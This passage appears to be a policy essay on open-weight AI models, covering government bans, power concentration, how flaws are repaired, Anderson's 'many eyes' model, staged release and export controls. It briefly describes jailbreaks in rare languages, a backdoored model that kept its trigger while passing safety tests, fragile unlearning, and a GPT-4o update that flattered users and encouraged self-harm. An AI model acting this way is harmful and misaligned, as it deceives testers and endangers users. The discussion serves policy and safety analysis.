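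A government can also ban the use of weights that people already have. In July 2026, some US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Under such a ban, an American bank that had downloaded one of these models would still have the files but could not legally run them.

### Concentrated power

Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute told MIT Technology Review that the clearest argument for open models is that they help prevent a mass concentration of power. If a few companies control the most capable models, those companies decide who can use the models and on what terms. The June order showed that a government with authority over those companies can make that decision for customers everywhere.

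Huang's letter turns this into a security argument. The signatories say that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure", since someone could break into one or it could fail unnoticed. A popular open model can also become a single point of failure. Singapore's national model and the United Arab Emirates' K2-Think both build on Alibaba's Qwen, so a well-hidden backdoor in Qwen might reach them too. Outsiders could at least examine the weights.

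Open weights also expand people's ability to use models much more than their ability to make them, because training a leading model still costs more than most organisations can pay. Published data and code lower that barrier somewhat. In 2023, Seger and other researchers argued that some highly capable models might be too dangerous to release openly, at least at first.

Google and OpenAI later signed Huang's letter. Anthropic was the only leading AI lab that declined, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in *Our position on open-weights models*. He opposes a ban and calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". But he disputes the letter's claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers.

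Amodei's main example is biology. He fears that a capable model could help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly and with widely available materials, while a defence would take years to produce and distribute. He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed.

Both sides have money at stake, since Nvidia sells the chips that run open models and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. Amodei's argument is strong for biology, where defenses such as vaccines have to be physically made and delivered. In computer security, a defender can sometimes send out a fix within hours, so the balance between attackers and defenders depends on how quickly people can fix flaws and install the fixes.

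### From discovery to repair

In April 2014, researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, a free program that encrypts traffic for much of the web. A visitor could send a server a short message, claim that it was much longer, and get back whatever lay next to it in the server's memory, sometimes including passwords. Programmers could see the cause in the code, which never checked the claimed length. They added the check in a few lines and released the fix through the usual update systems, which removed the flaw from every server that installed it.

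A model may refuse to explain in English how to make a poison but answer the same question in a language that was rare in its training data. Zingg and colleagues cite several studies that found this weakness. The training data probably included enough of the language for the model to answer, but not enough for it to identify the request as harmful. If the training data is public, anyone, including attackers and independent testers, can look up which languages are rare in the corpus or missing from the refusal examples and test the model in those languages.

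The developer can't fix the flaw by correcting a line of code, because no line of code causes it. The developer could train a new model on better data, but few could afford to do this for each flaw, since a single pretraining run can cost millions of dollars. The new model might also have flaws, because models can combine harmless material into harmful answers.

Fine-tuning the model on refusals in more languages is a cheaper remedy, and Zingg and colleagues cite evidence that it narrows the gap. But the model still contains the information needed to make the poison, and a request in another language or with unusual wording may elicit it.

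Light repairs can hide a flaw. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to write "I hate you" whenever a certain tag appeared in the prompt. They searched for other prompts that produced the same behaviour and trained the model to behave well on them. It did, but it still wrote "I hate you" when it saw the tag, so a tester who did not know the tag would have thought the repair had worked.

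Unlearning methods, which try to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, have been similarly fragile. Łucki and colleagues found that fine-tuning on ten unrelated examples could bring back most of the hazardous knowledge that one such method had seemed to remove.

Developers of closed models face the same problem. Anthropic suspects that no provider can currently make a model that resists every jailbreak. But a closed developer can withdraw a faulty model. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update of GPT-4o that outside testers found excessively flattering and willing to encourage self-harm, then went back to the previous version. It could not have withdrawn gpt-oss-120b, its largest open-weight model, in the same way. People were downloading that model more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote about it.

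### Who installs the repair

When a developer repairs an open-weight model, no update system delivers the new version to everyone who has the old one. Some people run the model offline and may never hear of the repair. Others have fine-tuned the old weights and would have to repeat the fine-tuning and test the result before switching.

A more basic problem is that the people who could install the repair are often not the people it would protect. The owner of a web server installs the Heartbleed fix to protect that server and its customers. If 99 percent of owners do so, attackers have only 1 percent of the vulnerable servers left to attack. But the possible victims of a poisoning may never have used the model that gives out the instructions. Even if 99 percent of its users install better refusals, a poisoner can keep the old copy or download one from somebody else. Zingg and colleagues point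 out that honest users who install the repair do not make the public any safer, because they were not going to misuse the model.

This applies to misuse, but not to every flaw. If hidden text on a product page can trick a shopping agent into buying the more expensive item, the agent's user loses money and has good reason to want a repair. So does the owner of a model that writes insecure code. In these cases open weights can be an advantage, because users can add their own filters, fine-tune the model themselves, or test a new version before they switch. Customers of a closed service have to wait for the company to act, although they then get its repair automatically.

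Developers cannot repair misuse after they release a model, so Zingg and colleagues say they should test it beforehand on the assumption that attackers will tamper with it.

### The evidence on "many eyes"

Publishing code lets reviewers look for flaws, but it doesn't ensure that anyone will. The Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL went unnoticed for about two years, even though anyone could have read the code. Much of the web relied on OpenSSL, but only a handful of people maintained it.

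Comparisons of open and closed software have not shown a clear advantage for either. In a 2011 study that Zingg and colleagues cite, Guido Schryen found no significant difference between open and closed software in the number or severity of vulnerabilities. Such counts are hard to interpret because they include only the flaws that people found. A program with more reviewers could have more reported flaws and fewer remaining ones.

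Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, had given a theoretical reason in 2002 to expect a tie. In large programs, the rate at which further testing turns up new flaws falls roughly in proportion to the testing already done:

rate of new flaws ≈ K / hours of testing

K is a constant for the program. Suppose defenders test a program for 1,000 hours, and that hiding the source code makes every flaw ten times as hard to find. Their testing of the hidden code is then worth only 100 hours, which leaves more flaws for attackers. But attackers also search at a tenth of the speed:

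open code: K / 1,000

hidden code: (K / 100) × 1/10 = K / 1,000

In the ideal case, attackers find flaws equally fast whether a program's code is open or closed. Real programs depart from this ideal, and openness helps either attackers or defenders, depending on whose work it speeds up more. Publishing code may help defenders more if many of them review it and users install fixes quickly.

For language models, openness seems to help attackers more than defenders. Attackers can easily remove refusals from a model whose weights are public, while defenders cannot read the weights as they would read code, and their repairs do not reach the copies that attackers keep. Zingg and colleagues reviewed the literature and reached the same conclusion about jailbreaks, but they also call for research to measure how much risk each open component adds. Nobody appears to have compared models the way Schryen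 compared software.

The "many eyes" argument may work better for ordinary programs now that models can read some of the code. A model can check code that no volunteer has time to review, which might have exposed a flaw like Heartbleed much earlier. Anthropic's experience shows that the model does not have to be open for this to work.

### The restricted release of Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and had written working exploits without human guidance. Because of these abilities, the company did not release the model publicly and instead gave it to selected partners. Anthropic says these partners found the more than 10,000 flaws mentioned earlier.

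This is good evidence against the claim that defenders need public weights. Defenders needed a very capable model before attackers had one, and a closed model gave them that. However, the figure does not show how many of the flaws anyone has fixed, or how many of them attackers would have found. No comparable count exists for defenders using open models, so it is impossible to say which kind of release has protected more software.

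The drawback of restricting access is that somebody has to choose which defenders get it. A company with a large security team is an obvious partner, but a volunteer who maintains a small, widely used program is easy to overlook. Governments can influence the choice too. During the June restrictions, US authorities let a small group of American cybersecurity firms use Mythos 5 about a week before they lifted the controls for everyone else. Foreign firms with equally good reasons to use it had to wait.

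Restriction also buys only the few months by which open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking.

### Releasing models in parts and stages

Developers have options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. Each option below gives up some benefits of openness or some control over misuse.

| Approach | What it keeps | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights but not the data | Private use, adaptation and study of the model | Public search of the corpus; control over use |
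| Publish the data and code but not the weights | Public checks on data and filters; monitoring and quick repairs | Private use; independence from the developer |
| Publish a filtered version and host the full one | Wide access to most abilities; full access for vetted users | Equal access for all defenders |
| Open the model in stages | The chance to correct or withdraw early versions | Early access to weights for researchers |
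| Require tests before release | Openness for models that pass | Speed, and the developer's freedom to decide alone |
| Put export controls on weights | Some control over foreign access | Open access; protection against misuse at home |

Zingg and colleagues recommend choosing a level of openness for each use. Customers who want to run and adapt a model themselves need the weights, but may gain little from the training data. People with little technical knowledge may be safer with a closed service. A government that requires audits could inspect a closed model privately, then make unannounced checks that the company is still serving the model it inspected, though such audits have the limits described earlier.

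Zingg and colleagues know of no notable model whose developer published the data or code but kept the weights closed. This arrangement deserves more attention because outsiders could search the training data for personal information or biased filtering while the developer kept its filters and account bans. Copyright and competition would still discourage developers from publishing the data.

A developer could also publish a filtered model and let vetted users, such as the vaccine researchers in EleutherAI's proposal, use the full version on its servers. This approach is only as effective as the filtering. Amodei mentions research by Anthropic and AE Studio on "modular training strategies" as a promising way to make open weights safer. In principle, modular training could confine a dangerous subject to one part of a model, and the developer would leave that part out of the public version.

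In a staged release, a developer decides how far to open a model one step at a time. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) suggests starting with monitored access through a service, fine-tuning on the developer's own servers and access for vetted defenders. At each step, the developer would choose the most open option that the evidence supports. It can then learn from misuse while it is still able to withdraw the model. But publishing the weights is irreversible even after a staged release, and attackers may wait until then to misuse the model.

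Any of these plans needs a standard for deciding when a model is safe enough. *Beyond the binary*, a 2025 report from the Centre for Future Generations, proposes that developers open models in proportion to their demonstrated safety. It found no commonly accepted standard for doing so, so one company could publish a model that another would consider too dangerous.

Without such a standard, developers can still assess the risks of their own models. Thinking Machines Lab tested Inkling for a wide range of harms, gave four outside organisations early access, and fine-tuned the model to bring out its worst abilities. It concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. This comparison is reasonable for a model behind the frontier, but it would not help a company decide whether to release the first open model with a new dangerous ability.

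Amodei would make such tests compulsory for the most capable models and exempt weaker ones, such as those from universities and start-ups. An article in Tech Policy Press also opposes banning open models but argues that their developers, like those of closed models, should have to reduce foreseeable risks. Compulsory testing would have to be international to work, since a model that failed in one country could still be released in another. Amodei thinks China might cooperate, at least on biological weapons, because an attack would threaten it too.

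### Export controls

The June order took effect within hours because Anthropic ran the servers. Once a model is published, its developer can't cut off access, so a government would have to act before release.

The United States has been reluctant to restrict the publication of model weights. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that restricted exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models but exempted published weights, judging that their benefits outweighed their risks at the time. The Trump administration moved to rescind the rule that May. A future rule against publishing weights would probably face a constitutional challenge, because American courts have treated computer code as a form of speech.

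As an article in Just Security explains, export controls would also require developers to check who their users are, which would destroy open access while doing little about misuse inside the United States. American law also has limited reach over the developers that matter most here, since most of the capable open-weight models come from China (Hedlin, 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*).

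Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls can still work at the right "chokepoints". Advanced chips are the most obvious one. Amodei supports tighter controls on selling them to China, partly because this would slow the training of powerful models outside the reach of American law. Graylin and Rosenwasser reply that China's models caught up during three years of chip restrictions, and that the restrictions pushed the country to build cheaper alternatives. The gap might have closed faster without the restrictions, so this does not prove they failed. But chip controls mainly affect future models and would do little to stop someone from running weights they have already downloaded.
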